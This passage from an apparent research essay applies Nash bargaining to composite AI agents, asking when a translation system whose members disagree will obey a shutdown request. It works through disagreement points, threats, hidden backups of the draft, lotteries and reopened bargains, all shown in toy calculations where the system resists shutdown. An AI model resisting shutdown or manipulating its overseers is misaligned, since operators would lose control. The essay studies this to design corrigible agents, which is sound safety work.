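We can compare the proposals using the translation system. Shutting down halfway through the book is still worth 20 to A, which sides with the operators, and 1 to B. Finishing the book first is worth 2 to each. The system now has two more options. It can finish the current chapter and then shut down, which is worth 12 to A and 1.6 to B, or it can keep running and scramble the draft, which is worth 0 to each. Either member can block a shutdown, and either can scramble the draft. The members have equal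 weights and can't use lotteries.

A natural candidate for the disagreement point is whatever happens if the agent does nothing, since no agreement can then leave a member worse off than inaction would. But "doing nothing" is ambiguous for a running machine. If the operators' request takes effect unless someone intervenes, inaction means shutdown, and A vetoes everything else, as before.

If the system keeps working until it takes some step to stop, inaction means carrying on as now, and the disagreement point is (2, 2). *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) says Nash interpreted the point as the status quo, which is close to this reading. The argument for this choice is that nobody ends up worse off than at present. The drawback is again that a member content with the default vetoes everything else, as B here vetoes both shutdown and stopping after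 the chapter.

The disagreement point could also be the outcome when each member acts alone and chooses its best response to the others. In the forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor favours a point of this kind because the members would carry it out if talks failed. In the example, B would block the shutdown and keep translating, and A would only make things worse for itself by scrambling the draft, so the point is again (2, 2). If A alone controlled the power switch, it would turn the system off and the point would be (20, 1).

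Acting alone doesn't always have a single result. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, imagines two roommates in the only available apartment in town. If they can't agree on rules for cleaning and inviting friends, they still have to live together, but we don't know how. Vartiainen chooses the agreement and the reference point together, as the pair with the largest product of gains. For the translation system's four options, this rule pairs shutdown with the scrambled draft. The reference point is then an outcome bad for both members, whether or not anybody expects it.

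Failing to agree might instead lead to open conflict. In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics give the example of two siblings dividing an inheritance of 10 euros. If they went to court, 7 euros would go on lawyers' fees and other costs, the stronger sibling would get 2 and the weaker one 1. Nash's solution equally splits the 7 euros they save by agreeing, which gives them 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics object that the siblings could fight over those 7 euros too, and the stronger one would again get twice as much as the weaker one. Each partial agreement leaves less to fight over and creates a new disagreement point, until the siblings end up with 6.67 and 3.33. For the translation system, suppose A and B would keep undoing each other's work and end up with (1, 0.5). Shutdown then scores 9.5, but stopping after the chapter scores 12.1.

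A more pessimistic candidate is each member's maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself even if all the others do their worst. No member has reason to accept less, and the low starting point leaves room for many agreements. But for a group of people, it means comparing every proposal with a world in which everyone else tries to make your life as bad as possible. In the example, each member can scramble the draft, so the point is (0, 0) and the system shuts down.

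In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) consider the "anti-utopia point", which gives each member its lowest utility from any available option. These lowest utilities can come from different options, so the point needn't be a possible outcome. With this disagreement point, no member vetoes anything. In the example the point is also (0, 0), because the members can inflict the worst outcome on each other.

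Diskin and Felsenthal (2007), in *Individual rationality and bargaining*, use a higher minimum. They argue that a rational bargainer shouldn't accept less than they would get from their worst efficient (Pareto-optimal) agreement, or less than they could get by acting unilaterally. An earlier article, *The Bargaining Problem Revisited*, used experiments to argue that people sometimes bargain from such a "minimum utility point". Every option in the example except scrambling the draft is efficient, so A's minimum is 2 and B's is 1. Shutdown then gives B no gain and finishing the book gives A none, so only stopping after the chapter gives both a gain.

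| If the members fail to agree | Disagreement point | Gains from shutdown | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system shuts down | (20, 1) | (0, 0) | shut down |
| The system carries on as now | (2, 2) | (18, −1) | finish the book |
| Each member acts alone | (2, 2) | (18, −1) | finish the book |
| The members fight | (1, 0.5) | (19, 0.5) | finish the chapter |
| Each gets its guaranteed minimum | (0, 0) | (20, 1) | shut down |
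| Each gets its worst possible outcome | (0, 0) | (20, 1) | shut down |
| Each gets its least from an efficient option | (2, 1) | (18, 0) | finish the chapter |

The system shuts down if shutdown is the disagreement point or if disagreement would be terrible for both members. B prevents an immediate shutdown when B would do reasonably well without an agreement.

### Impatience, breakdown and outside options

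Economists had to choose a disagreement point when they applied Nash's solution to wages and prices. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, approached this problem by modelling two bargainers who take turns making offers until one accepts. The bargainers have a reason to settle because they are impatient or because the talks might break down, and the right disagreement point depends on which reason applies.

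Suppose Alice and Bob are haggling over 100 dollars and are equally impatient, so that a dollar in the next round is worth only $\delta$ dollars now. Let $x$ be the amount that whoever makes an offer can expect to keep. Someone who refuses an offer gets to make the next one, which is worth $\delta x$ now. The person making the offer therefore has to give up $\delta x$ and keeps the rest:

$$x = 100 - \delta x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{100}{1+\delta}$$

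Whoever makes the first offer keeps 52.63 dollars if $\delta$ is 0.9 and 50.25 dollars if $\delta$ is 0.99. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches 50–50. This is the Nash solution with a disagreement point of (0, 0), the payoffs Alice and Bob would get if they haggled forever. If Bob's discount rate is twice Alice's, she gets two thirds of the money, as if she had twice his bargaining weight.

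Now suppose Alice and Bob don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a small risk that an outside event ends the talks, leaving Alice with 30 dollars and Bob with nothing. Anyone who refuses an offer risks that event, so the 30 dollars affects every offer. As the risk shrinks, the split approaches 65–35. Alice gets her 30 dollars plus half of the remaining 70, so the disagreement point is (30, 0).

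An outside option, by contrast, sets a limit on the agreement but isn't the zero from which we measure gains. Suppose Alice and Bob are impatient again, and Alice can leave after refusing any offer and collect 30 dollars elsewhere. Bob is already offering her about 50, so she would lose about 20 by leaving, and he can ignore the possibility. If she could get 60 elsewhere, he would have to give her 60, but no more.

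| What Alice could get elsewhere | If she can choose to take it | If she gets it only when talks break down |
|---|---|---|
| 30 dollars | 50–50 | 65–35 |
| 60 dollars | 60–40 | 80–20 |

Impatience and breakdown can also matter together. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* gives the general formula. If talks break down at rate $\lambda$, and member $i$ has discount rate $\rho_i$ and would be left with $b_i$, its disagreement utility is

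$$d_i = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \rho_i}\, b_i$$

When the two rates are equal, Alice's 30 dollars counts as 15, and she gets 57.50. The formula leaves out what she could get by walking away, which matters only if it is more than the agreement would give her.

These results depend on the bargaining procedure. If Alice could leave immediately after Bob refused her offer, she could present that offer as final. Bob believes her in some equilibria but not in others. With three bargainers, any division can be an equilibrium if $\delta$ is at least one half. The model therefore helps little in designing a composite agent with many members.

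### What plays these parts inside one agent

A trained neural network may contain nothing like an exchange of offers. Its designer or modeller then simply has to pick a disagreement point. But some composite agents could deliberate in real time, and for them the economists' question has an answer. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* says that in wage talks during a strike, the disagreement point should be what each side receives while the strike lasts. For the translation system, this would be whatever the machine does while A and B are deadlocked.

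If the system keeps translating during a deadlock, B has no reason to hurry and the disagreement point is near (2, 2). If it pauses, the operators get most of what they asked for and the draft stays half-finished, so the disagreement point is close to (20, 1). A designer could make shutdown more likely, without changing what any member wants, by having the system stop work whenever its members can't agree.

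A composite agent plausibly faces a risk of breakdown too, because operators who see a machine delaying a decision may shut it down. Shutdown is then the breakdown outcome, and the disagreement point is again (20, 1).

An outside option is harder to find. A member would have to leave the composite and pursue its goal alone, perhaps by copying itself to another computer, and most members of a single agent probably can't leave. If B could get 0.8 by leaving, that option shouldn't affect the agreement, since even shutdown gives B 1.

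### A veto without a zero

The difference between an outside option and a disagreement point also follows from axioms, without a model of haggling. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, study groups in which smaller coalitions can walk away together. They show that the solution still maximises the product of gains, but only over options that no coalition can block. A coalition blocks an option if it has an alternative that is better for all its members. Each individual's gain is their payoff minus what they would get from inaction, and coalitions' threats affect the choice only by ruling options out.

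Most of their axioms are versions of Nash's. The new one, the expansion axiom, concerns a choice between two options that no coalition can block. If the solution includes one of them, there must be some way to scale up everyone's payoffs from both options, without changing the threats, that keeps that option in the solution.

This example shows why subtracting threats is excluded. Suppose the options are (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4), and a rule first subtracts 1 from the payoffs of the first two members because of what they could get as a pair. The products are then $2 \times 2 \times 1$ and $1 \times 1 \times 4$, so the options tie. If we increase all payoffs by 10 percent but still subtract 1, the products become about 5.8 and 6.3, so (3, 3, 1) loses. It also loses under any larger increase, which violates the axiom.

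Vohra and Ray also treat an individual's outside option as a limit if it differs from that individual's payoff from inaction. A member can therefore veto shutdown even when shutdown doesn't score zero. Suppose the translation system's disagreement point is (0, 0), but B could get 1.55 by leaving. Shutdown would have the highest score, 20, but B blocks it because B would get only 1. The system then stops after the chapter, which scores 19.2. If we instead subtracted 1.55 from B's payoffs, B would gain only 0.05 from stopping after the chapter, and that option would score 0.6. The system would finish the whole book, which would score 0.9.

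The reverse happened earlier, when the draft would survive half-finished and shutdown scored zero even though B had no reason to block it. So when a designer says that every member has a "veto" over shutdown, we still don't know whether shutdown is a zero outcome, because the veto depends on what a member could get elsewhere, while the zero depends on what it gets if nothing happens.

With three or more members, there may be no agreement that everyone will stick to. Vohra and Ray describe three identical countries that benefit equally from one another's pollution control. If all three cooperate fully, each can get a payoff of 3.46. But a country that leaves while the other two keep cooperating gets 3.50, because it still benefits from their efforts. No division of the total keeps all three in the agreement, so only two cooperate. A composite agent whose members could act separately might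 have the same problem.

### Moral theories, which can't walk away

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face a similar problem in modelling someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. They treat the theories as bargainers and weight each by the person's credence in it, or how probable the person thinks it is. The bargaining is only a metaphor, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore ask which disagreement point would make the method give good advice. They try to reach conclusions that hold for any disagreement point, and they note when the choice matters.

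Besides the anti-utopia point and "doing nothing", they consider a random dictator, which picks one theory with probability equal to its credence and lets it decide. This gives the translation system an even chance of shutting down or finishing the book, worth (11, 1.5) on average. A vetoes finishing the book and B vetoes shutdown, so the system stops after the chapter.

One of their examples shows why using the worst outcome as the disagreement point is risky. Abdullah runs a grant programme and has four proposals. He splits his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

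| Proposal | Value if all creatures count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiment is a terrible proposal and shouldn't affect the choice among the others, but it does if Abdullah gives the two theories equal credence. Without it, the worst values are 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease wins with gains of 5 and 9. With it, the worst values are −50 and 0, and cash wins with a score of 600, against 585 for eradicating the disease. To fix this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose taking the worst values only from efficient options, which is close to Diskin and Felsenthal's proposal.

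This remedy creates many zero outcomes, because each member now gains nothing from its least favourite efficient option. If the translation system could only shut down or finish the book, both options would score zero. If lotteries were allowed, the Nash solution would be a coin flip, as it was for Alice and Bob's hat. The system would then shut down only half the time, which a designer who wants reliable shutdown wouldn't accept.

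The results also depend on whether we bundle decisions. Suppose Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a million dollars on reducing extinction risk or on helping homeless people. One of her moral theories cares much more about the money, and the other cares much more about the killing. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, she flips a coin for each, and the average result is worth 0 to both theories. If they bargain over both choices at once, each theory gets its way on the issue it cares about most, which is worth 9 to both. A member that loses from shutdown might accept it as part of a larger bargain, even if it would veto a proposal that covered only shutdown.

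Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of the standard approach, which maximises expected moral value. For composite agents, I think their most useful lesson is that without a natural disagreement point, the members' preferences don't determine which one to use, and we can only choose by looking at the behaviour each produces.

### Training a network by bargaining

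Machine-learning researchers have already used Nash bargaining in practice, with a disagreement point they chose themselves. A network that learns several tasks at once has to combine their gradients, which show how to change its parameters to improve at each task. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) treats the tasks as the members, bargaining over every update. A task's gain is the approximate reduction in its error, and the disagreement point is to leave the parameters unchanged.

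If $g_i$ is the gradient of task $i$, the Nash solution is to move in the direction $\sum_i \alpha_i g_i$, where the positive weights $\alpha_i$ satisfy

$$\alpha_i \, g_i^{\top} \Bigl(\sum_j \alpha_j g_j\Bigr) = 1 \quad \text{for every task } i$$

Suppose that two tasks have gradients at right angles, one with length 1 and the other with length 100. If we add the gradients and take a step of length 1, the tasks gain 0.01 and 100. If we use the Nash weights, 1 and 0.01, a step of the same length gives gains of 0.71 and 71. The second task's gain falls by less than a third, while the first task's gain becomes 71 times as large.

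Navon and colleagues consider scale invariance the only one of Nash's axioms that isn't natural for this problem, but they defend it because it stops the largest gradient from dominating. On a quantum chemistry benchmark, their network did 62 percent worse on average than networks trained separately for each task. By the same measure, the best rival method did 77 percent worse, and a network trained on the sum of the errors did 178 percent worse.

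The method also has a problem when a task's error reaches its minimum. The task's gradient is then zero, so no small update can improve it, and every update scores zero, even one that would help the other tasks without harming this one. Navon and colleagues' formula doesn't apply at such points, and near them a task with a tiny gradient can get a very large weight. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a version of the method that trains language models on several rewards and caps the weights for numerical stability.

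Several later methods keep the same disagreement point. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) gives the tasks unequal bargaining power and describes disagreement as keeping the current parameters and ending the optimisation. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) applies the idea to combining specialised parts of a network. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025) keeps Navon and colleagues' game but solves it with a different bargaining rule.

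Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, use a different disagreement point. They divide the network's parameters into blocks and train each block to reduce only its own error, until no block can reduce its error much further by changing alone. They use these errors as the disagreement point, then train the blocks cooperatively to improve on them. In a test with three blocks, each responsible for one region of a fluid-flow equation, this worked better than several established methods.

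Cooperation starts at the disagreement point, where every gain is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Foglia and colleagues keep the logarithm finite by replacing each gain $g$ with $\tfrac{1}{5}\ln(1+e^{5g})$, plus a tiny constant. A gain of 0 then counts as about 0.14, and a gain of −1 as about 0.001. This also removes each block's veto, because a large enough gain for one block can now make up for a loss to another. Losing the veto may be fine for solving equations, but a composite agent's designer might want to keep it.

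### Threats and other ways to move the point

Members have a reason to manipulate the disagreement point, because a member gets a better deal if its own disagreement utility rises or another member's falls, even if disagreement never happens. Nash modeled this in 1953 with a threat game, which *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* describes. Both players first commit to what they will do if the talks fail. Their threats determine the disagreement point, and Nash's solution then determines the agreement.

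Suppose the translation system's members would each act alone if they failed to agree, and each would get 2. With this disagreement point of (2, 2), the system finishes the book. Then A commits to scrambling the draft if there is no agreement, which lowers the disagreement point to (0, 0). Shutdown now has the largest Nash product, so the system chooses it and A's utility rises from 2 to 20. B has no threat that would prevent this. A doesn't have to scramble the draft, but the threat works only if A really would, even though doing so would leave A with 0 instead of 2.

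B can respond by raising its own disagreement utility. If B keeps a backup of the half-finished draft where A can't reach it, the disagreement point becomes (0, 1). Shutdown is then a zero outcome, and the system stops after the chapter. The backup raises B's utility from 1 to 1.6, although nobody ever uses it.

Diffractor warns that a rule based on threats encourages everyone to invent nastier ways to hurt each other. If you acquire a weapon that costs you nothing to use and that your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 not to use it. Diffractor proposes counting only what each side would do as a best response if the talks failed. A's threat then has no effect, because scrambling the draft isn't in A's interest.

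But there may be many sets of best responses, and it isn't clear how to extend the idea to larger groups, as Diffractor acknowledges. One commenter on the post objects that an agent free to choose its policy could choose to carry out its threats, which would make them credible. The commenter adds that agents might change their preferences before bargaining to move the disagreement point.

Someone can even manipulate the worst-outcome rule without threatening anybody. If Abdullah used that rule, a person who cared only about humans could submit the rat experiment just to move the money from eradicating the disease to cash. This would work only by lowering the disagreement utility of the theory that counts all creatures.

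Vohra and Ray's separation weakens one of these incentives. If we treat B's backup as an outside option worth 1 and keep the disagreement point at (0, 0), B can't block shutdown, because shutdown also gives it 1. The system then shuts down, and B gains nothing from the backup. B would benefit only from an alternative good enough to rule out shutdown. But the separation doesn't stop A from lowering B's disagreement utility, because we still subtract that utility from B's payoffs.

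A designer can prevent both kinds of manipulation by fixing the disagreement point in advance. Navon and colleagues do this by setting it to no update, which no task can change. An agent that predicts for itself what would happen without an agreement is easier to manipulate, because its members can change the prediction by changing the world, as B does with its backup. But a fixed point may be wrong. If the designer sets B's disagreement utility to 0 but B could get 1.6 by refusing to cooperate, the system may choose a shutdown that B has good reason to resist.

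## Whether chances are averaged before or after multiplying

How a composite agent handles risk depends on more than its disagreement point. When the result of a choice is uncertain, the agent can average each member's gains over the possible outcomes and then multiply the averages, or multiply the members' gains within each outcome and then average the products. The order affects whether the agent treats a small chance of shutdown as an ordinary drawback or as something to avoid almost regardless of what it must give up.

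### Three rules

Write $g_i(o)$ for member $i$'s gain in outcome $o$, $p(o)$ for the probability of that outcome and $w_i$ for the member's weight, and suppose that no gain is negative. The average-first rule finds each member's expected gain and then multiplies:

$$\prod_i \Bigl(\sum_o p(o)\, g_i(o)\Bigr)^{w_i}$$

Nash's theory averages before multiplying, because his bargainers compare lotteries by their expected gains. Garrabrant's definition of geometric rationality does the same, taking an ordinary expectation over outcomes and then a geometric one over members. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) also uses this order to score lotteries over assignments, and measures each agent's gain relative to what it would get from a uniformly random assignment.

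The multiply-first rule multiplies the gains within each outcome and then averages the products:

$$\sum_o p(o) \prod_i g_i(o)^{w_i}$$

The fully geometric rule takes a geometric expectation over outcomes as well as members, so the order makes no difference:

$$\prod_o \prod_i g_i(o)^{w_i\, p(o)}$$

With a single member whose gain is its wealth, this is the Kelly criterion.

The rules differ most in how they treat zeros. An average-first score is zero only if some member gets nothing in every possible outcome. A multiply-first score is zero only if every possible outcome leaves at least one member with nothing. A fully geometric score is zero if any member gets nothing in any possible outcome, however improbable.

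### A small risk of shutdown

Suppose two equally weighted members each gain 10 if their system keeps running and 0 if its operators shut it down. If the system complies, there is a 10 percent chance of shutdown. Resisting cuts that chance to 1 percent, but the effort lowers each member's gain from running to 8.

| Rule | Score for complying | Score for resisting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first | 9 | 7.92 | comply |
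| Multiply first | 9 | 7.92 | comply |
| Fully geometric | 0 | 0 | tie |

The average-first and multiply-first scores are identical because the two members always gain the same amount, and the geometric average of two equal numbers is that number. Under both rules, a risk of shutdown lowers the score only by the gains that the members would expect to lose. Resisting would be worthwhile only if it left each member with more than 9.09 while the system ran.

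The fully geometric rule scores both options zero, since both carry some risk of a zero. If the system breaks the tie by minimising the probability of a zero, as the limit rule described earlier does, it resists, even if resisting leaves each member with a gain of only 0.001. If resisting removed the risk completely, the system wouldn't need a tie-breaker. Complying would still score zero, so the system would resist as long as doing so left every member with a positive gain.

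Making shutdown slightly better than zero doesn't change this choice. If each member gains 0.5 from shutdown, the fully geometric score is 7.41 for complying and 7.78 for resisting. The system complies only if shutdown is worth more than about 0.86 to each member. Under the other two rules, it complies whatever shutdown is worth.

### Fair on average or fair every time

The average-first and multiply-first rules can give different results when luck favors one member over another. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a learning system that serves two users. One policy has equal chances of giving them (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other always gives each of them slightly less than one half. The average-first rule scores the random policy 0.5 and selects it. The multiply-first rule scores it 0, because one user always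 gets nothing, and selects the other policy.

Fan and colleagues prefer the multiply-first rule because they don't want to count a policy as fair if it is unfair every time it runs. But both users expect more from the random policy, so the rule overrides a unanimous preference. Fan and colleagues also prove that finding a policy arbitrarily close to the best one under this rule is computationally intractable, even when nothing in the environment is random. Their proof turns the problem of dividing indivisible goods, which is known to be hard, into a sequence of decisions about who gets the next item. The best policy under the average-first rule, by contrast, can be computed efficiently.

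In reinforcement learning with several objectives, averaging first is called "scalarised expected returns" and multiplying first is called "expected scalarised returns". Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) explain in *It's a matter of timescale* when each is appropriate. A company that processes many videos every day cares about its average results, while a patient who will have a treatment only once cares about that one result. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) also recommends averaging first for repeated runs and multiplying first for single ones. Permanent shutdown happens at most once, so this reasoning favours multiplying first. A system that its operators pause and restart every week is more like the video company, so the same reasoning leans towards averaging first.

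Mertens and colleagues also describe a rule that scores each time step separately and adds the scores. A composite agent that multiplied its members' gains at each step and then added the products would lose only the products from later steps if it were shut down.

Multiplying first also makes the choice of exponents matter. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (Igarashi and Oh, 2026) proves that the two orders agree if the members' utilities are independent of each other and we use the plain product, without exponents, because the expected product of independent quantities equals the product of their expected values. In one of the paper's examples, Tina fishes only for tuna and Sam only for salmon, and they must divide three fishing grounds. Two of the grounds yield 5 tons of each fish. For each species independently, the third has a 1 percent chance of yielding 1,000 tons and otherwise yields nothing.

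If Tina gets both known grounds and Sam gets the unexplored one, each expects 10 tons, and the plain product is 100 in either order. If they take one known ground each and Sam also gets the unexplored one, the product is only 75. So the first division scores higher in either order, although it gives Sam a 99 percent chance of catching nothing. With exponents of one half, it still scores higher under the average-first rule, but under the multiply-first rule it scores 1 and the second division scores 5.66. A designer who multiplies first therefore has to choose the exponents carefully. Igarashi and Oh's result doesn't cover shutdown, because shutdown affects all the members at once.

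### Drawing lots over shutdown

Averaging first can also make a composite agent willing to draw lots. When the half-finished translation would survive a disagreement, the gains were (20, 0) from shutdown and (2, 1) from resisting, and the system resisted however much A gained from shutdown. Now suppose the members can agree to shut down with probability $q$ and resist otherwise. A's expected gain is $20q + 2(1-q)$, or $2 + 18q$, and B's is $1-q$. The product is

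$$(2+18q)(1-q) = 2 + 16q - 18q^2$$

The product's derivative, $16 - 36q$, is zero when $q$ is 4/9, so the system shuts down with a probability of about 44 percent. A's expected gain is then 10 and B's is 5/9, so the product is about 5.6, compared with 2 for resisting outright.

To see how the probability depends on A's stake, let A gain $G$ from shutdown. The same calculation gives

$$q = \frac{G-4}{2(G-2)}$$

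| A's gain from shutdown | Probability of shutdown |
|---|---|
| 4 or less | 0% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 20 | 44.4% |
| 200 | 49.5% |
| 20 million | just under 50% |

The probability approaches one half as A's stake grows, but never reaches it. The limit is A's bargaining weight, so if A had 90 percent of the weight, the probability would approach 90 percent. The product leads to more shutdown when the members can draw lots than when they can't, but still too little for a designer who wants the system to obey every request.

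Drawing lots is never optimal here under the other two rules. Under the multiply-first rule, shutdown adds nothing to the score, so any chance of it lowers the total. Under the fully geometric rule, any chance of shutdown makes the score zero.

### After the draw

Suppose the members draw lots and the result is shutdown. A composite that keeps its agreement shuts down. One that bargains again considers only its current choice. B gains nothing from shutdown, so shutdown scores 0, resisting scores 2, and the composite resists. If it could draw lots again, it would prefer a new draw to either definite result, so it would keep drawing until it ran out of time and then resist. With or without redraws, its probability of shutting down falls from 4/9 to zero.

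If B can count on reopening the bargain, its expected gain rises from 5/9 to 1, while A's falls from 10 to 2. A would therefore want an agreement that B can't undo, such as one that connects the random draw directly to the power switch.

People often change their minds in a similar way. In an experiment in *When fair Isn't fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020), participants most commonly chose the option that was fair before the uncertainty was resolved, then switched to the option that was fair afterwards. Andreoni and colleagues say this could be inconsistency over time, but it could also mean that people don't judge choices only by their consequences.

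### The married couple

Garrabrant argues that a composite agent should keep its agreement, and gives the example of a married couple. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob to Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options, they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80 percent chance of a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob already gains so much from the plan.

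Garrabrant doesn't give utilities, but these fit the story if the disagreement point is (0, 0):

| Destination | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Boston | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| California | 10 | 2 | 20 |

With Atlanta as the fallback, Bob expects 8.2 and Alice 2.2, for a product of 18.04. With Boston as the fallback, they expect 8.8 and 2, for a product of 17.6. So the chance of California changes their choice between Atlanta and Boston, even though that choice matters only if California falls through.

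This violates the independence axiom, since both plans include the same chance of California. Garrabrant rejects the axiom because a group can reasonably care about how its members fare across all possibilities, including those that didn't happen.

The usual warning is that someone could exploit the couple. After the job falls through, a stranger offers to let them switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. A couple that bargained again at that point would pay, although they could have planned on Boston for free. Garrabrant's couple would refuse, because Bob's good prospects in California were part of the deal. Garrabrant also suggests that they might move to Atlanta even if they had never discussed a fallback, because they would have agreed to it.

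One reply saves the axiom by describing the outcomes more fully. Moving to Atlanta after missing out on California may be a different outcome from moving there when California was never possible, in which case the couple can rank the two differently without violating independence. In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, a post that argues against the axiom, Thornley makes a similar point about people who would be especially disappointed to win nothing when the chance of winning nothing was only 1 percent. The post's author answers that if we can always redescribe outcomes like this, no behaviour could violate the axiom, so it would be no guide to how to choose. The couple's description would also have to include how likely the job was, because if its chance had been only 10 percent, the product would have favoured Boston as the fallback, by 9.2 to 5.5.

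Other critics suggest Bob should compensate Alice and move to Boston. Garrabrant agrees that if the couple could transfer utility at a fixed exchange rate, they should maximise the sum and make a side payment. He chose a decision this big because compensation might be impossible. Some critics also deny that a couple has preferences of its own, and see the product as merely a procedure for making joint decisions. Garrabrant asks why we should then think that Bob has preferences.

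A more serious problem for Garrabrant's argument is that the couple could carry out their agreement without violating independence, by switching to a weighted sum of their utilities once they had chosen the plan. With a weight of 1 on Alice's utility and 0.27 on Bob's, California scores 4.70, Atlanta 3.27 and Boston 3.08. The couple would go to California if they could and to Atlanta otherwise, and would have no reason to change their minds when the job fell through.

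This works less well for the translation system. A weighted sum can support its draw only if B's gain counts for 18 times as much as A's. Shutdown and resisting then both score 20, so the system is indifferent between honouring the result and going back on it. Even a tiny extra benefit from resisting would make resisting the better option.

### Is it rational to keep the agreement?

*On The Independence Axiom* describes a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond, who showed that independence follows from two requirements, that you carry out the plans you make and that you judge each choice only by what is still possible. An agent that violates independence must therefore give up at least one of them. Garrabrant's couple gives up the second, an approach called resolute choice. A "sophisticated" chooser instead predicts what it will do later and plans around that. A sophisticated translation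 system would foresee that it would ignore a draw for shutdown, so it would resist.

Thornley objects that resolute choosers either act against their preferences when the time comes or change them, and changing them doesn't defend the original preferences. *On The Independence Axiom* replies that an agent's preference can be about the whole plan, and so never change. This answer is less convincing for a composite agent. The composite may have a stable preference for the plan, but B still wants the translation finished and will lose out if the system complies, so something has to stop B from reopening the bargain.

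On the other hand, bargaining afresh can be worse for everyone. *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (Gustafsson 2021) shows this for a moral theory that gives extra weight to people with poor expectations. If the theory does this with logarithms, it ranks options the same way as the average-first rule. Suppose a coin toss determines which choice two members face. After heads, the possible gains are (10, 10) or (16, 5), and after tails, (10, 10) or (5, 16). If they bargain after the toss, they choose (10, 10) either way, because its product is 100 and the unequal option's is 80. But if they had planned to take the unequal option whichever way the coin landed, each would have had an expected gain of 10.5.

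Gustafsson nevertheless doubts that keeping the plan is the right solution. We would have to say which moment the plan dates from, and any choice seems arbitrary. It also seems strange to care about expectations from before the coin toss when we already know how it landed. The first objection can be answered if the members actually made an agreement, because the plan then dates from that agreement. But the members of a trained neural network may never have agreed to anything, in which case a designer would have to choose the moment for them.

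Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, considers two timing conditions, linearity and concavity, on how a group's choices before it resolves its uncertainties relate to its choices afterwards. A group that satisfies Pareto optimality and linearity must use a utilitarian rule. A group that satisfies Pareto optimality, Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives and concavity must use either a utilitarian or an egalitarian rule. The Nash solution is neither, so it can't meet either timing condition.

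### Bargaining before the request

Whether the translation system obeys a shutdown request can depend on when A and B bargain. Suppose they bargain before they know whether the operators will ask for shutdown. If the system carries on, the gains are (2, 1), whether or not there is a request. If the chance of a request is $r$ and the system always complies, A's expected gain is $2 + 18r$ and B's is $1 - r$. These are the same formulas as for drawing lots, with $r$ in place of $q$, so the product of the expected gains rises until $r$ reaches 4/9.

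If the chance of a shutdown request is 10 percent, the members agree to comply every time, because that promise gives a product of 3.42, compared with 2 for a promise never to comply. If the chance is 60 percent, they agree to comply with only about 74 percent of requests, which brings the overall chance of shutdown back to 4/9. The promise is useful only if the system keeps it, because members who bargained again after a request would resist.

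Early bargaining would also give the system a reason to provoke shutdown requests if they were rare, because the product rises with the chance of a request until that chance reaches 4/9. That would violate the requirement that the system not seek the instruction to shut down.

*Geometric UDT*, a post on updateless decision theory, proposes a different safeguard for early bargains. In this theory, an agent chooses a policy before it sees any evidence and then sticks to it. An AI system might not yet know whether people value puppies or rainbows. If whichever value is correct applies equally to worlds where people want the other thing, making rainbows everywhere has an expected value of 100, compared with 95 for giving people what they turn out to want. An updateless system would therefore make rainbows even after learning that people wanted puppies.

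To prevent this, the post has the two hypotheses bargain in advance. The disagreement point is what each would get if the system learned from the evidence without bargaining, so neither can do worse by bargaining early. The resulting policy still maximises expected utility, but with different probabilities from the ones the system started with. However, two directly opposed hypotheses would again make every product zero, so the system couldn't recognise improvements that would help the other hypotheses.

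We can use the same safeguard for composite agents by setting the disagreement point at what the members would get if they bargained again from scratch. In the coin-toss example, both members would accept the plan that raises their expected gains from 10 to 10.5. But B would veto any plan that includes a chance of shutdown, because bargaining after the request would let it finish the book. The safeguard therefore protects B from a bad early bargain but also makes the translation system resist shutdown again.

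## Designs in which one member wants shutdown

A zero can also make the system obey a shutdown request, as in the design mentioned earlier, where one member gets zero if the system disobeys.

### A member that gets nothing from disobedience

*Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem*, a 2024 post by an author who uses the initials A.H., works this out for an agent with two members. The agent takes a first action, sees whether anyone has pressed its shutdown button, and then takes a second action. The task member cares only about the work, so its utility $T$ depends on the two actions and not on the button. The shutdown member's utility $S$ has three possible values:

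- $c_H$ if someone presses the button and the agent shuts down
- $c_L$ if someone presses the button and the agent carries on
- $c_M$ if nobody presses the button

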